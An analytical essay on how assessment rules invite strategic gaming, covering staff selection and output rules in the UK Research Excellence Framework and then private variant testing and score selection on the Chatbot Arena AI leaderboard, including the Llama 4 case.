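The two researchers would slightly improve the department's average for outputs, and entering them brings in more money in every case. But with a poor fourth case study, entering them lowers the department's GPA while raising its funding by about 2 per cent. Kerridge (2018), in *Hitting the QR sweet spot*, indicates how a lower GPA might affect rank. In History, a fall from 3.02 to 2.93 meant dropping from 30th to 38th. If the two researchers had only 2\* outputs, entering them with a 1\* case study would reduce both GPA, to 2.85, and funding, to 97.

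Many departments seem to have faced this choice and stayed small. The RSS counted 384 submissions just below a threshold and 52 just above. Kerridge, who ran research services at the University of Kent, compared submission sizes with those of 2008, when there were no case studies, and found that the earlier sizes were spread much more evenly. This makes it unlikely that departments of 14 or 24 people are naturally common. Pinar and Unlu (2022) found the same bunching in a peer-reviewed study, *Did submission rules affect the submission sizes of the units...*, and suggest that some departments made their submissions smaller because they lacked another good case study.

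Times Higher Education's *Careers at risk after case studies 'game playing', REF study suggests* (2015) reports an analysis by Tim Horne of Coventry University, who found spikes in submissions below the thresholds in every main panel and every type of university. At Durham, 18 of 23 submissions were within one FTE of a threshold, when we would expect no more than about one in five by chance. Horne was wary of drawing conclusions about single universities, but Durham's figure is hard to dismiss. REF's official results page, *Cardiff University*, lists submissions of 14.99, 54.70 and 74.95 FTE, all just below a threshold.

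Durham's pro vice-chancellor for research said the university had aimed to make the best submission it could within the rules. Graeme Rosenberg, the REF manager, confirmed that under the rules, the number of staff was meant to determine the number of case studies, not the reverse.

Bunching does not prove that all these departments left people out. Kerridge suggests that some may have moved researchers into a less suitable unit of assessment that had room below its next threshold. The thresholds also can't explain most of the omissions. Even if each of the 384 submissions had dropped ten people, the total would be 3,840, or about 11 per cent of those left out of departments that made a submission. This rough calculation misses any department that stopped two or three FTE short.

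### Selection rates by group

HEFCE found that universities selected 67 per cent of eligible men and 51 per cent of eligible women in departments that made submissions. The rates were 60 and 44 per cent when departments that entered nobody were included. The gap had narrowed slightly since 2008, when universities selected 67 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women. It was widest among staff aged between 45 and 55.

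Some of the gap reflects the different subjects in which men and women work. Universities selected 31 per cent of eligible staff in Education, where most were women, and 79 per cent in the unit covering electrical engineering and materials, where few were women. But many subjects also had a gap between men and women. In the unit that includes nursing and dentistry, universities selected 45 per cent of eligible men and 26 per cent of eligible women, while in Classics they selected 90 per cent of each.

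HEFCE used statistical models to compare similar people, allowing for age, subject, institution, working hours, career stage and whether someone had a PhD, among other things. It expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. They were about 1.05 for women and 1.99 for men, so the ratio of women's odds to men's is about 0.53, where 1 would mean equal odds.

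| Comparison | Selection rates | Ratio of odds | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 51%, 67% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Staff with and without a declared disability | 47%, 61% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Black and White UK nationals | 35%, 56% | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Asian and White UK nationals | 56%, 56% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Black and White staff from outside the EU | 46%, 76% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Asian and White staff from outside the EU | 60%, 76% | 0.46 | 0.79 |

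The adjustments explain much of the gap in most cases, but not all of it. Among UK nationals, Asian and White staff were selected at the same rate, and a gap appears only when HEFCE compares people with similar characteristics. The adjusted gap for disability is about as large as the one for sex, but HEFCE does not mark it as statistically significant, probably because far fewer staff had declared a disability.

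The adjusted gaps could reflect bias in selection, differences in research records or both, because HEFCE had no direct measure of research quality and relied on stand-ins such as qualifications and career stage. Adjusting could also hide unfairness. HEFCE ran a second version of the model that allowed for job grade, but warned that promotion may itself be unequal and that selection for the REF may help someone get promoted. Including grade hardly changed the gaps in the table.

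HEFCE plotted how selective each institution was against the gap between its selection rates for men and women, and found little sign of a relationship. Most institutions selected men and women at different rates, but highly selective ones did not consistently have wider gaps. This counts against the idea that selectivity itself produced the gap, although HEFCE made the comparison only for sex and did not adjust the figures for subject or career stage.

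### Effects on careers

Well before 2014, academics worried about being left out. Times Higher Education reported that during the 2008 exercise a professor at Oxford Brookes set up an online "castaway" group for colleagues whose universities had not submitted them. Universities typically said that being left out would not harm anyone's career, but many academics did not believe them.

In *'Excellence' and Exclusion*, Watermeyer and Olssen (2016) gather reports of harm from 2014. The University and College Union had heard of universities threatening omitted staff with loss of research time, a move to a teaching-focused contract, or formal procedures for poor performance. In a Guardian poll on workplace bullying, 73 per cent of 1,366 respondents thought the REF was adding to a bullying culture. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer such a poll, so the figure is weak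 evidence of how common bullying was. Kelly goes further than the union, writing that universities typically put omitted staff on teaching-only contracts.

Watermeyer and Olssen also calculate that Russell Group universities omitted 5,941 FTE staff, or 21 per cent of those eligible. But their table lists 34,462 eligible FTE staff, which makes the share 17 per cent. They appear to have divided by the number of staff entered instead of the number eligible.

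The case-study thresholds made these worries more serious, because a researcher could be left out for reasons unrelated to their work. Patrick Dunleavy of the London School of Economics told Times Higher Education that universities may have sacrificed careers for their own convenience. *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*, Stern's review, adds that the usual requirement of four outputs disadvantaged people who spent time in industry or government, or worked part-time while raising a family.

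Some people clearly suffered, but it is unclear how many, or how much of the harm came from omission itself. To find out, someone would need to follow omitted researchers for several years and compare them with similar colleagues whose universities entered them. Otherwise, a stalled career might be due to the weak publication record that led to the omission.

### Gaming and legitimate strategy

The RSS blames strategic omission on both the thresholds and the league tables. We have much better evidence for the thresholds, which visibly affected the size of submissions. But if a university left someone out to raise its GPA, its records would look the same as if it had judged that person's work too weak to earn funding.

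Every institution in the top ten by GPA except Cardiff had entered at least 80 per cent of its eligible staff, and the universities that entered fewer than 10 per cent mostly had low GPAs. This is only weak evidence that leaving people out didn't help, because selection may still have lifted many of the universities that entered few staff above where they would otherwise have been. Cardiff Metropolitan rose from 103rd on GPA in 2008 to 41st in 2014, when it entered 35 FTE staff out of 381.

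Stern's review describes other tactics, based on responses to a call for evidence. Some universities gave fractional contracts to researchers who worked abroad and had little to do with the university. Others hired researchers shortly before the census date, which pushed up salaries for a few people in demand. Fractional contracts could benefit a university because someone on 0.2 FTE could supply as many as four outputs, the same as a full-time colleague, but added only 0.2 to the staff total that determined the number of case studies.

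HEFCE's data give a rough upper limit on the number of tactical appointments. Universities selected 68 per cent of eligible staff with contracts between 0.2 and 0.4 FTE, compared with 63 per cent of full-time staff and 39 per cent of those between 0.6 and 0.8. The high rate for small contracts could reflect tactical hiring, but it could also reflect semi-retired professors, and after HEFCE's adjustments the odds of selection were lower for these staff than for full-time staff. Universities selected 2,250 people on these contracts, about 4 per cent of everyone selected. Even if all of them were tactical appointments, they were far fewer than the 45,000 people left out, though the practice could still have mattered in a small department.

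Selection was also expensive. The 2008 exercise cost £66 million, and the 2014 exercise cost an estimated four times as much, or slightly less. Stern attributes many of universities' administrative costs to finding people with four strong outputs and documenting why others had fewer. The 2014 estimate may be too high, because work done for the REF is hard to separate from ordinary research management.

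Much of this selection was arguably legitimate. The rules allowed it, and the funding formula paid nothing for outputs below 3\*. Stern accepts that universities "will and should have strategies" for recognising excellent research, but objects to tactics that raise scores without helping research or staff in the longer term. In Times Higher Education's *Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) results, 2008*, HEFCE's David Sweeney argued that the share of staff left out said little about research quality, and that publishing it would penalise universities whose priority was working with employers. Coventry may have had other strengths. It entered 13 per cent of its eligible staff in 2014 and, according to Wonkhe, had the best results in that year's National Student Survey.

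Sweeney's argument defends universities that left people out better than it justifies withholding the figures. A university that concentrates on teaching can explain why it entered few researchers, but readers need to know what share it entered before they can judge the explanation. Brunel had decided that selection was bad management. Its deputy vice-chancellor for research told Times Higher Education that hiring people to do research and then leaving them out "sends a very mixed message", so the university entered almost everyone doing research. It came joint 75th on GPA.

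## Before and after: what happened when universities lost the choice of staff

Brunel chose to enter almost all its staff in 2014. In the next round, in 2021, every university had to enter all staff with significant responsibility for research. The published averages rose, though we might expect them to have fallen if leaving people out had inflated them. But the funding bodies had also cut the number of outputs a department had to submit per person, which gave universities more choice over which outputs to submit.

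### Stern's proposal and the 2021 rule

Stern recommended that universities submit all research-active staff, and that the number of outputs required from a department depend on its size instead of being fixed for each person. He suggested an average of two per FTE, with some people supplying none and others as many as six. He also recommended that only the university where a researcher had produced an output could submit it, so that universities could no longer acquire past work by hiring researchers shortly before the deadline. *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* offered principles and left the exact formulae to others.

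The funding bodies adopted a modified version. The 2021 rule required 2.5 outputs per FTE, with at least one and no more than five from each person, according to a commentary on the education website EdCentral. The funding bodies also replaced "research-active" with "significant responsibility for research". Staff had this responsibility if their university gave them explicit time and resources for independent research and expected it of them as part of the job. Each university applied that test to its own staff.

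The hypothetical department of 40, whose stronger half would average 3.4 stars and weaker half 2.4, would have had to submit 100 outputs. To rely as heavily as possible on its best people, it could have submitted five outputs from each of its best 15 and one from each of the other 25. If each person's outputs were equally good, the department would have averaged 3.2 stars. That is probably too low, because people asked for a single output would supply their best.

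The new rule also made it more profitable to count weaker researchers. At the 2014 rates that Kelly calculated, a researcher with only 2\* outputs would have added about £7,800 a year to Southampton's funding for Education. With a quota for the whole department, the same person would have added the department's average of about £17,700 per head, as long as the department could find another 2.5 outputs of its usual standard, only one of which had to be by that person.

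### More staff, fewer outputs, higher grades

According to the official results, universities submitted almost half as many staff again in 2021 as in 2014, but slightly fewer outputs.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff submitted (FTE) | 52,000 | 76,000 |
| Outputs submitted | 191,000 | 186,000 |
| Outputs per FTE | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Outputs graded 4\* | 22% | 36% |
| Outputs graded 3\* | 50% | 47% |
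| Overall profile at 4\* | 30% | 41% |
| Overall profile at 3\* | 46% | 43% |

A smaller quota can raise grades even if nobody's research has improved. The number of outputs per person fell by about a third. If universities had dropped the weakest third of their 2014 outputs, they would have kept all their 4\* work, and its share would have risen from 22 to about 33 per cent. That is most of the increase to the 36 per cent recorded in 2021.

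But the 2021 submissions also covered another 24,000 FTE staff, presumably including many whom universities would previously have left out. The number of 4\* outputs rose from about 42,000 to about 67,000. It would have stayed at about 42,000 if the additional staff had produced none and everyone else had done as well as in 2014. The increase was roughly one 4\* output per additional FTE, compared with an average of about 0.8 per FTE selected in 2014. Either the people left out in 2014 were better than their omission implied, or something else was also raising grades.

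Several things could explain the rise in grades between 2014 and 2021. The publication period was seven years instead of six, and a productive researcher could supply five outputs instead of four. The panels had different members, who may have marked more generously. Research may also have improved. The share of outputs graded 4\* had already risen from 14 per cent in 2008 to 22 per cent in 2014, while universities still chose their staff. The overall profile is even harder to compare, because the weight on outputs fell from 65 to 60 per cent and the weight on impact, which panels graded more highly, rose from 20 to 25 per cent. Applying the new weights to the 2014 grades would have added about one percentage point to the overall share at 4\*.

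The rules changed for all universities at once, so there is no control group. The closest substitute is the few universities, such as Cambridge and Queen's, that entered about 95 per cent of their eligible staff in 2014. Losing the choice of staff made little difference to them, but their quota of outputs fell like everyone else's. If average grades rose less at highly selective universities than at these, the difference would be a better estimate of how much selecting staff had raised grades. The estimate would still be rough, because most of the selective universities started with lower grades and had more room to improve.

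### Where the choice of staff went

Universities left out roughly 45,000 eligible people in 2014. If all of them had been included in 2021, the total should have grown by much more than 24,000 FTE, especially as universities employed more academics by then. Part-time work explains some of the shortfall, because the 45,000 is a count of people rather than FTE. But many of the people whom universities would have left out under the old rules were probably ineligible under the new ones.

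The 2014 count included some academics whose contracts mentioned research but who did none, and a test based on time and resources would rightly exclude them. But the university controls the time and resources. If it gives a lecturer a full teaching load, that person no longer has significant responsibility for research, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the university was planning its teaching or its REF submission.

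A teaching-only contract still removed someone from the count, as it had in 2014. According to HESA, such contracts grew from about a quarter of academic posts in the mid-2010s to nearly a third by 2019–20. The timing is consistent with universities moving weaker researchers out of the REF, but also with rising student numbers or greater reliance on hourly paid teachers. The totals don't separate new teaching posts from researchers' posts that became teaching-only.

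The 2021 rules also gave universities reasons both to exclude staff and to include them. Before 2021, a university could keep someone out of its submission by not entering them. Afterwards it had to change or reclassify their job, so it had a stronger reason to do that than in 2014. But each person kept in now earned the department its average rate of funding and required only one output, so a university interested mainly in money had less reason than before to exclude anyone.

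Better evidence would come from tracking individual staff to see how many moved from a teaching and research contract to a teaching-only one at the same university shortly before the census date of 31 July 2020, and whether they had weaker publication records than colleagues who stayed on teaching and research contracts. Without that evidence, the growth in teaching-only contracts justifies little more than suspicion.

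### The rules for 2029

REF 2029 (2025), in guidance finalised on 11 November 2026, further separates the size of a submission from the people whose work is in it. The size of each unit, which the guidance calls its volume, will come from the staff records that universities already send to HESA, rather than from a list of staff on a census date.

The detailed volume rules from REF 2029 (2025) calculate a unit's volume by averaging those records over two academic years, 2025–26 and 2026–27. The volume includes only teaching-and-research contracts with significant responsibility for research and research-only contracts held by independent researchers. The unit must submit 2.5 outputs per FTE, rounded to the nearest whole number, so a unit with a volume of 10 must submit 25 and one with a volume of 7.3 must submit 18.

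Averaging over two years gives universities less reason to arrange contracts around a single date. The REF 2029 team may also ask a university to explain a major difference between its volume for the exercise and its record for 2027–28, which should discourage temporary reclassification. The second year is already under way, although the team has agreed a process with HESA for amending the REF-specific fields in the first year's records.

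Universities still write their own criteria for significant responsibility. They must base these criteria on what the job requires and may not consider the quality or quantity of someone's research. They therefore cannot openly exclude people on those grounds, which decided many cases in 2014. The guidance lists indicators of significant responsibility, such as a research allowance in a workload model or access to sabbaticals, and warns that criteria are probably inappropriate if they routinely exclude people who meet most of these indicators.

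A university must also submit to every unit of assessment where it has contracts that count towards volume, unless it gets an exception for a small unit. In 2014 it could enter nobody from a department.

The bigger change concerns outputs. In 2021 each person counted in the volume had to supply at least one. REF 2029 (2025) removes that minimum, a policy known as decoupling. A department need not submit work by everyone in its volume, and it can submit work by people outside it. It must have a "substantive link" to each output, meaning that it employed an author who made a significant contribution. The job must have included research and been at least 0.2 FTE for at least 12 continuous months. It must also have covered either the date of publication or the period when the author did the research, normally the two years before publication.

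This largely carries out Stern's idea of tying outputs to the university that supported them. A university that hires someone in 2027 cannot submit the articles they published elsewhere in 2024. The exception is books and other long projects, which a new employer can submit if the author arrived within five years of publication.

Universities still have a reason to hire researchers on fractional contracts. A researcher on 0.2 FTE adds half an output to the number the department must submit, but could supply five. The 12-month minimum and the ban on importing earlier articles make this advantage harder to exploit than in 2014, but do not remove it. A university may also submit the same output in more than one unit of assessment if it fits each subject, and the panels will grade it separately, so one excellent interdisciplinary paper could improve two profiles.

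Instead of meeting a minimum number of outputs per person, each unit must show in a written statement that its submission is representative. The statement must describe the range of the unit's research, explain how the chosen outputs reflect that range and give reasons for leaving out any area. Units are also expected to submit no more than five outputs that depend on the same person's employment, and must explain why if they exceed five.

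The June 2025 version of these rules set no maximum, and panels were going to grade how representative each submission was, according to REF 2029's change log. In December 2025 the team dropped the separate grade and added the expectation of five. REF 2029 (2026) calls five a "recommended maximum" in slides from January 2026, and the University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance* reports that Research England, which manages the exercise, has confirmed that it is a recommendation. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, describes much of what the November text added on outputs as working out the practicalities of these earlier decisions. The final guidance keeps a section on representative submissions, and universities must set out their procedures for achieving one in a code of practice.

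### A few strong researchers or a whole institution

The commentary on EdCentral warns that the 2029 rules may encourage universities to return fewer research staff, chosen because they are likely to perform well, instead of a broader group. It might happen in two ways. A university could classify fewer people as having significant responsibility for research, which would reduce its volume and probably its funding. Or it could count everyone towards volume and take its outputs from the best of them. The second costs much less, as the department of 40 shows:

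| Rules and choice | People supplying outputs | Outputs | Average grade | FTE counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, everyone entered | 40 | 160 | 2.9 | 40 |
| 2014, stronger half entered | 20 | 80 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 2021, as little as possible from the weaker half | 40 | 100 | 3.2 | 40 |
| 2029, nothing from the weaker half | 20 | 100 | 3.4 | 40 |

In 2014 the department could reach this average only by submitting half its staff. Under the 2029 rules it can reach the same average while counting all 40 people, without submitting more than five outputs per person. The conflict between funding and reputation has therefore mostly gone.

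The funding bodies would say that this misunderstands what they are measuring. When REF 2029 (2025) published the first version of the output rules, it described the framework as evolving towards assessing the research and environment of institutions rather than individuals. On that view no researcher is left out, because universities no longer enter individuals. If a department of 40 produces 100 excellent outputs, they count as the department's work whoever wrote them, and the grade misleads only readers who take it to describe the typical researcher.

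Decoupling can also make more people's work eligible. An output can have a substantive link to a university through any employee whose role includes an expectation of research, including staff who enable or support other people's research. Some of these employees would not have qualified for submission in 2014. With no list of submitted staff, a university can no longer tell someone that they are officially outside the REF, though it will presumably still know whose work it chose.

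Stern's recommendation to loosen the link between people and outputs is in tension with one of the purposes Stern listed for the exercise, which was to give individual academics a strong incentive to perform well. If a department can make its submission without work from half its staff, the exercise gives those staff less incentive, or at least leaves the university to provide one.

The requirement to be representative will probably not restrain universities much. Panels will not score the statement on representativeness directly, but will use it as context when they grade the unit's wider account of its strategy, people and environment. That account makes up two fifths of an element weighted at 20 per cent, or 8 per cent of the overall result. Outputs carry 55 per cent. If a department raises its outputs average from 3.2 to 3.4 by submitting nothing from its weaker half, it gains 0.11 on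 its overall GPA. The grade for its account would have to fall by about 1.4 stars to cancel that gain, and a panel is unlikely to mark a department down so heavily for concentration alone.

The requirement that outputs be representative is also mainly about research areas. The guidance asks units to cover the range of their research while submitting work of the highest quality, so a history department could cover medieval, early modern and modern history with outputs from only one or two people in each field. The outputs need not be typical of the department's work, as a representative sample in a survey would be.

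Panels will see some of the concentration. REF 2029 (2026) says in slides for a February meeting that panels will receive the number and percentage of substantive links with one, two, three, four, and five or more outputs. That breakdown leaves out people who supply nothing. A panel could roughly estimate their number by comparing the number of contributors with the unit's volume, but the estimate would be imprecise because contributors can include former staff and people outside the volume.

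It is too early to know what universities will do with this freedom. Bournemouth University's *REF mock exercise 2026 nominate your research outputs on BRIAN* (2026) announces the university's third formal rehearsal, in which anyone who conducts or supports research can nominate up to five outputs. The university says it wants to include the majority of its eligible staff while raising the quality of what it submits. This is only one university's stated plan, two years before the deadline, and it could still leave out a large minority of staff. The exercise also suggests that the internal reviewing that made 2014 so expensive will continue, but with universities reviewing outputs instead of people. Roberts expects any reduction in the burden to be fairly marginal.

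Even if submissions are heavily concentrated among a few staff, the 2029 averages should be easier to compare than those of 2014. In 2014, one department might have entered 95 per cent of its staff and another 50 per cent. In 2029, both will submit their best work in proportion to their size, at 2.5 outputs per FTE. Readers will still not learn how good the rest of the work is.

Nobody counts the outputs that a department could have submitted, so readers of the results won't know how much each department had to choose from. Two departments might each owe 100 outputs, with one having produced 400 and the other 150. If quality in both is normally distributed with the same average and spread, the best 100 of 400 would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 100 of 150 only about 0.5. The first department does produce more good work per head, so a higher grade is defensible,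 but readers would be wrong to infer that its usual standard is higher.

Once universities could no longer choose which staff to submit, their other choices therefore mattered more, including which contracts counted and whose outputs filled the quota. A similar rule for AI developers might require them all to report the same eight benchmarks. They could no longer leave out a benchmark on which a model did badly, but unless the rule also covered model variants and test runs, they could still try many and report the one that scored best on the eight.

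## Experiments: testing many variants and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, lets developers privately test many variants of a model before releasing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants there in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered one model twice to see how much its scores would differ. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings. Arena's operators also had a stake, and they disputed much of the paper.

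### From votes to scores

On Arena (formerly LMArena), a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) reports over three million votes and more than 400 models.

A plain share of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score, chosen so that the gaps between scores best predict who won. On Arena's scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this proportion of their battles:

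1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4 per cent of the time. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58 per cent of the time against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or about three points per place, so a little luck can move a model several places.

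Luck affects a model's score because each model gets a limited number of votes. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of a score against evenly matched opponents is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000.

### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Arena seems to remove private tests from the data it releases, so they also ran a script on the site between January and March 2025. The script started about 150 battles a day and prompted the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these 5,864 battles should not have affected the rankings.

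Judging by the answers, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Cohere had four, which the authors had entered for their own experiments. No other company had more than two, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

These counts are approximate, because models are not always right about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. Meta also lets other companies build on Llama, so a few of the 27 could have been someone else's. The counts could also be too low, because the script saw only a small sample of battles and *The Leaderboard Illusion* could not identify 14 other private models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* challenges several of the paper's figures but not the 27. The 27 may not all have been candidates for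 the same place on the leaderboard, since some could have been successive drafts or models of different sizes.

### Entering the same model twice

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a March 2025 test that entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them.

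If those are 95 per cent margins, each score had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the gap between them had one of about 15. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 17 points or more in about a quarter of such tests. LMArena objected, correctly, that the margins overlap and that the result is within the expected noise. But the copies were known to be equally good, and the test was meant to show that a developer who could discard the lower score would have gained four places from noise.

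The authors also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. If voters had no preference between the two versions, a gap that large would appear only about 3 per cent of the time, so they probably did prefer one. This assumes the authors did not pick the pair from several because of its wide gap. LMArena says it ran nine pre-release tests for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

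### How much 27 variants would gain

If all 27 of Meta's variants had been identical, the highest score would still be 2.0 standard deviations above the average, by the expected-maximum formula given earlier. The table shows this gain from luck alone in Arena points.

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
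| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points, and Singh and colleagues' appendix gives about 18, using an approximation that slightly overestimates the gain. Their estimates of the gain from luck are therefore closer than their language suggests. LMArena calls such boosts "minimal", but if places are three points apart, 11 points would raise a model almost four places.

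The larger dispute is about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average true score of 1200, but the paper gives two figures for the gain. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and the appendix give about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected top score. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in the scores, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place in Hays and colleagues' data. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require only about 27 points.

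The smaller gain is more believable, and the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes a 100-point gain in a version of the simulation that drew scores directly from a normal distribution. The later text describes simulating battles and fitting scores to them. The note's main criticism still applies, because the size of the gain depends mostly on the assumed differences between the variants.

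The note also criticizes the simulation for mixing up luck with real differences between variants. We can separate the two using an example from the paper's appendix, in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best of 27 variants would then score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters, and about 4 would be luck.

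Singh and colleagues count the winning variant's whole lead over the average variant as bias, and note that it would not disappear even with unlimited votes. LMArena counts only the part of the lead that is due to luck, arguing that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." LMArena seems right about the score itself. If Meta releases the winning variant, a score 38 points above the average variant's is accurate for the model that customers get.

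In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests several variants and the rival enters only one. That ranking can still be accurate about the models themselves, so someone choosing a model could rely on it, but it would mislead someone judging which company generally builds better models.

### What voters prefer and what else a model can do

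Private testing also gives developers data. Arena shares conversations with the companies whose models took part in them. Singh and colleagues collected more than three times as many prompts with three variants as with one. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received a combined 30 per cent.

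Private tests were only one reason for this. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34 per cent of sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 per cent. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

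To find out whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained copies of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The best result on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, was 112 per cent higher than the result without Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, going from 66.5 per cent without Arena data to 65.9 per cent with the most. Repetition may partly explain the gain on ArenaHard. In March 2025, more than a quarter of the prompts Cohere received from Arena were exact duplicates, as were 17 to 21 per cent in the other four months studied.

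LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the experiment does not show what the data would add to an Arena score. This objection fairly limits what the 112 per cent figure shows, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that a model can get much better at this style of test without getting better in general. The 38 points in the example above would reflect the real preferences of Arena's voters, but might matter little to someone choosing a model for accounting.

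### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard. Some users did not find it better than the models ranked below it, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one Meta had released for download.

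The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces part of Arena's statement on the case. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers, promised to list the downloadable version as well, and tightened its policy.

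More votes would not have solved this problem, because they would only have made the experimental version's score more precise, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta partly disclosed the difference by including the word "Experimental" in the name, but a reader who saw only "Llama 4 Maverick" in second place would have had no reason to suspect it.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later went further. In a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, as he was leaving to start a company, he said of Llama 4 that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened,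 but he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was on poor terms with the company's new AI leadership. His remark supports the suspicion that the problem went beyond Arena, but does not establish which scores it affected.

Reporting the best variant for each benchmark separately is more misleading than choosing one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten variants with the same expected score on each of eight benchmarks, and their true scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it releases the variant with the best average and reports that variant's scores, they will average about 1.1 points higher than a typical variant's but will be accurate for the released model. If it reports the best variant's score on each benchmark, every score will be about 3.1 points above average, and no single variant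 will achieve all eight.

### Arena's rules, then and now

Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it published a score only for the model a developer released, a policy it had designed to stop developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". Willison found this response disappointing. The policy stops a developer from attaching one variant's score to another, but the developer can still see all the private scores before choosing which variant to release.

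The two sides also disagree about whether this testing was secret. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answers that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs test more models because they build more. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes anonymous testing of unreleased models. But LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

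The May 2025 version added that statement. It also labelled a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though luck would be expected to add about 10 points to its best score if each model received 3,000 votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) closes that gap. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes arrive. Developers may still test multiple variants, with no stated limit beyond system capacity, and Arena still reports those results to them privately. They can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena will not stop testing a public one. A developer that wants a score just before release must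 confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena will remove the model if the released version differs. This rule addresses what happened in the Llama 4 case. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version with stricter rules on which models qualify, keeps the same terms for variants.

The new rules are looser in other ways. They let a model join the leaderboard after 1,000 votes, whereas the 2025 policy normally required 3,000, and a score based on fewer votes depends more on chance. They also do not specify how many fresh votes are enough.

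The effect of selection also depends on whether Arena keeps counting the private votes after release. Suppose the winner of 27 identical variants has 3,000 private votes and a lucky lead of 13 points. If Arena counts only votes cast after the release, the lead should disappear immediately. If it adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 private ones, three fifths of the lead, or about 8 points, will remain. After 30,000 new votes, just over 1 point will be left. LMArena says that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as votes accumulate, but the policy does not specify whether the private votes stay in the calculation. Hays and colleagues conclude that developers cannot benefit from luck in private tests as long as Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

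Counting only fresh votes would make Arena more like the REF, whose panels graded submissions afresh.

### Caps, full publication and ranking in advance

Singh and colleagues want Arena to limit the number of private variants and to stop developers from withdrawing scores they don't like. A cap would reduce the gain from luck but also make developers less likely to find a good variant. In the example with a true standard deviation of 20 points, cutting the variants from 27 to three would remove about 2 points of luck and 22 points of real improvement. A cap is easier to defend as a way to give small companies a fairer chance, or to stop developers from tuning their models to Arena's voters.

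Publishing every score would leave developers free to experiment. Readers could see how many variants a company had tried and how widely the scores varied, and could adjust the top score accordingly. The main obstacle is that companies do not want to reveal unreleased products, and Arena has always published results only for publicly available models. Publishing just the number of variants would reveal much less and still allow a rough correction.

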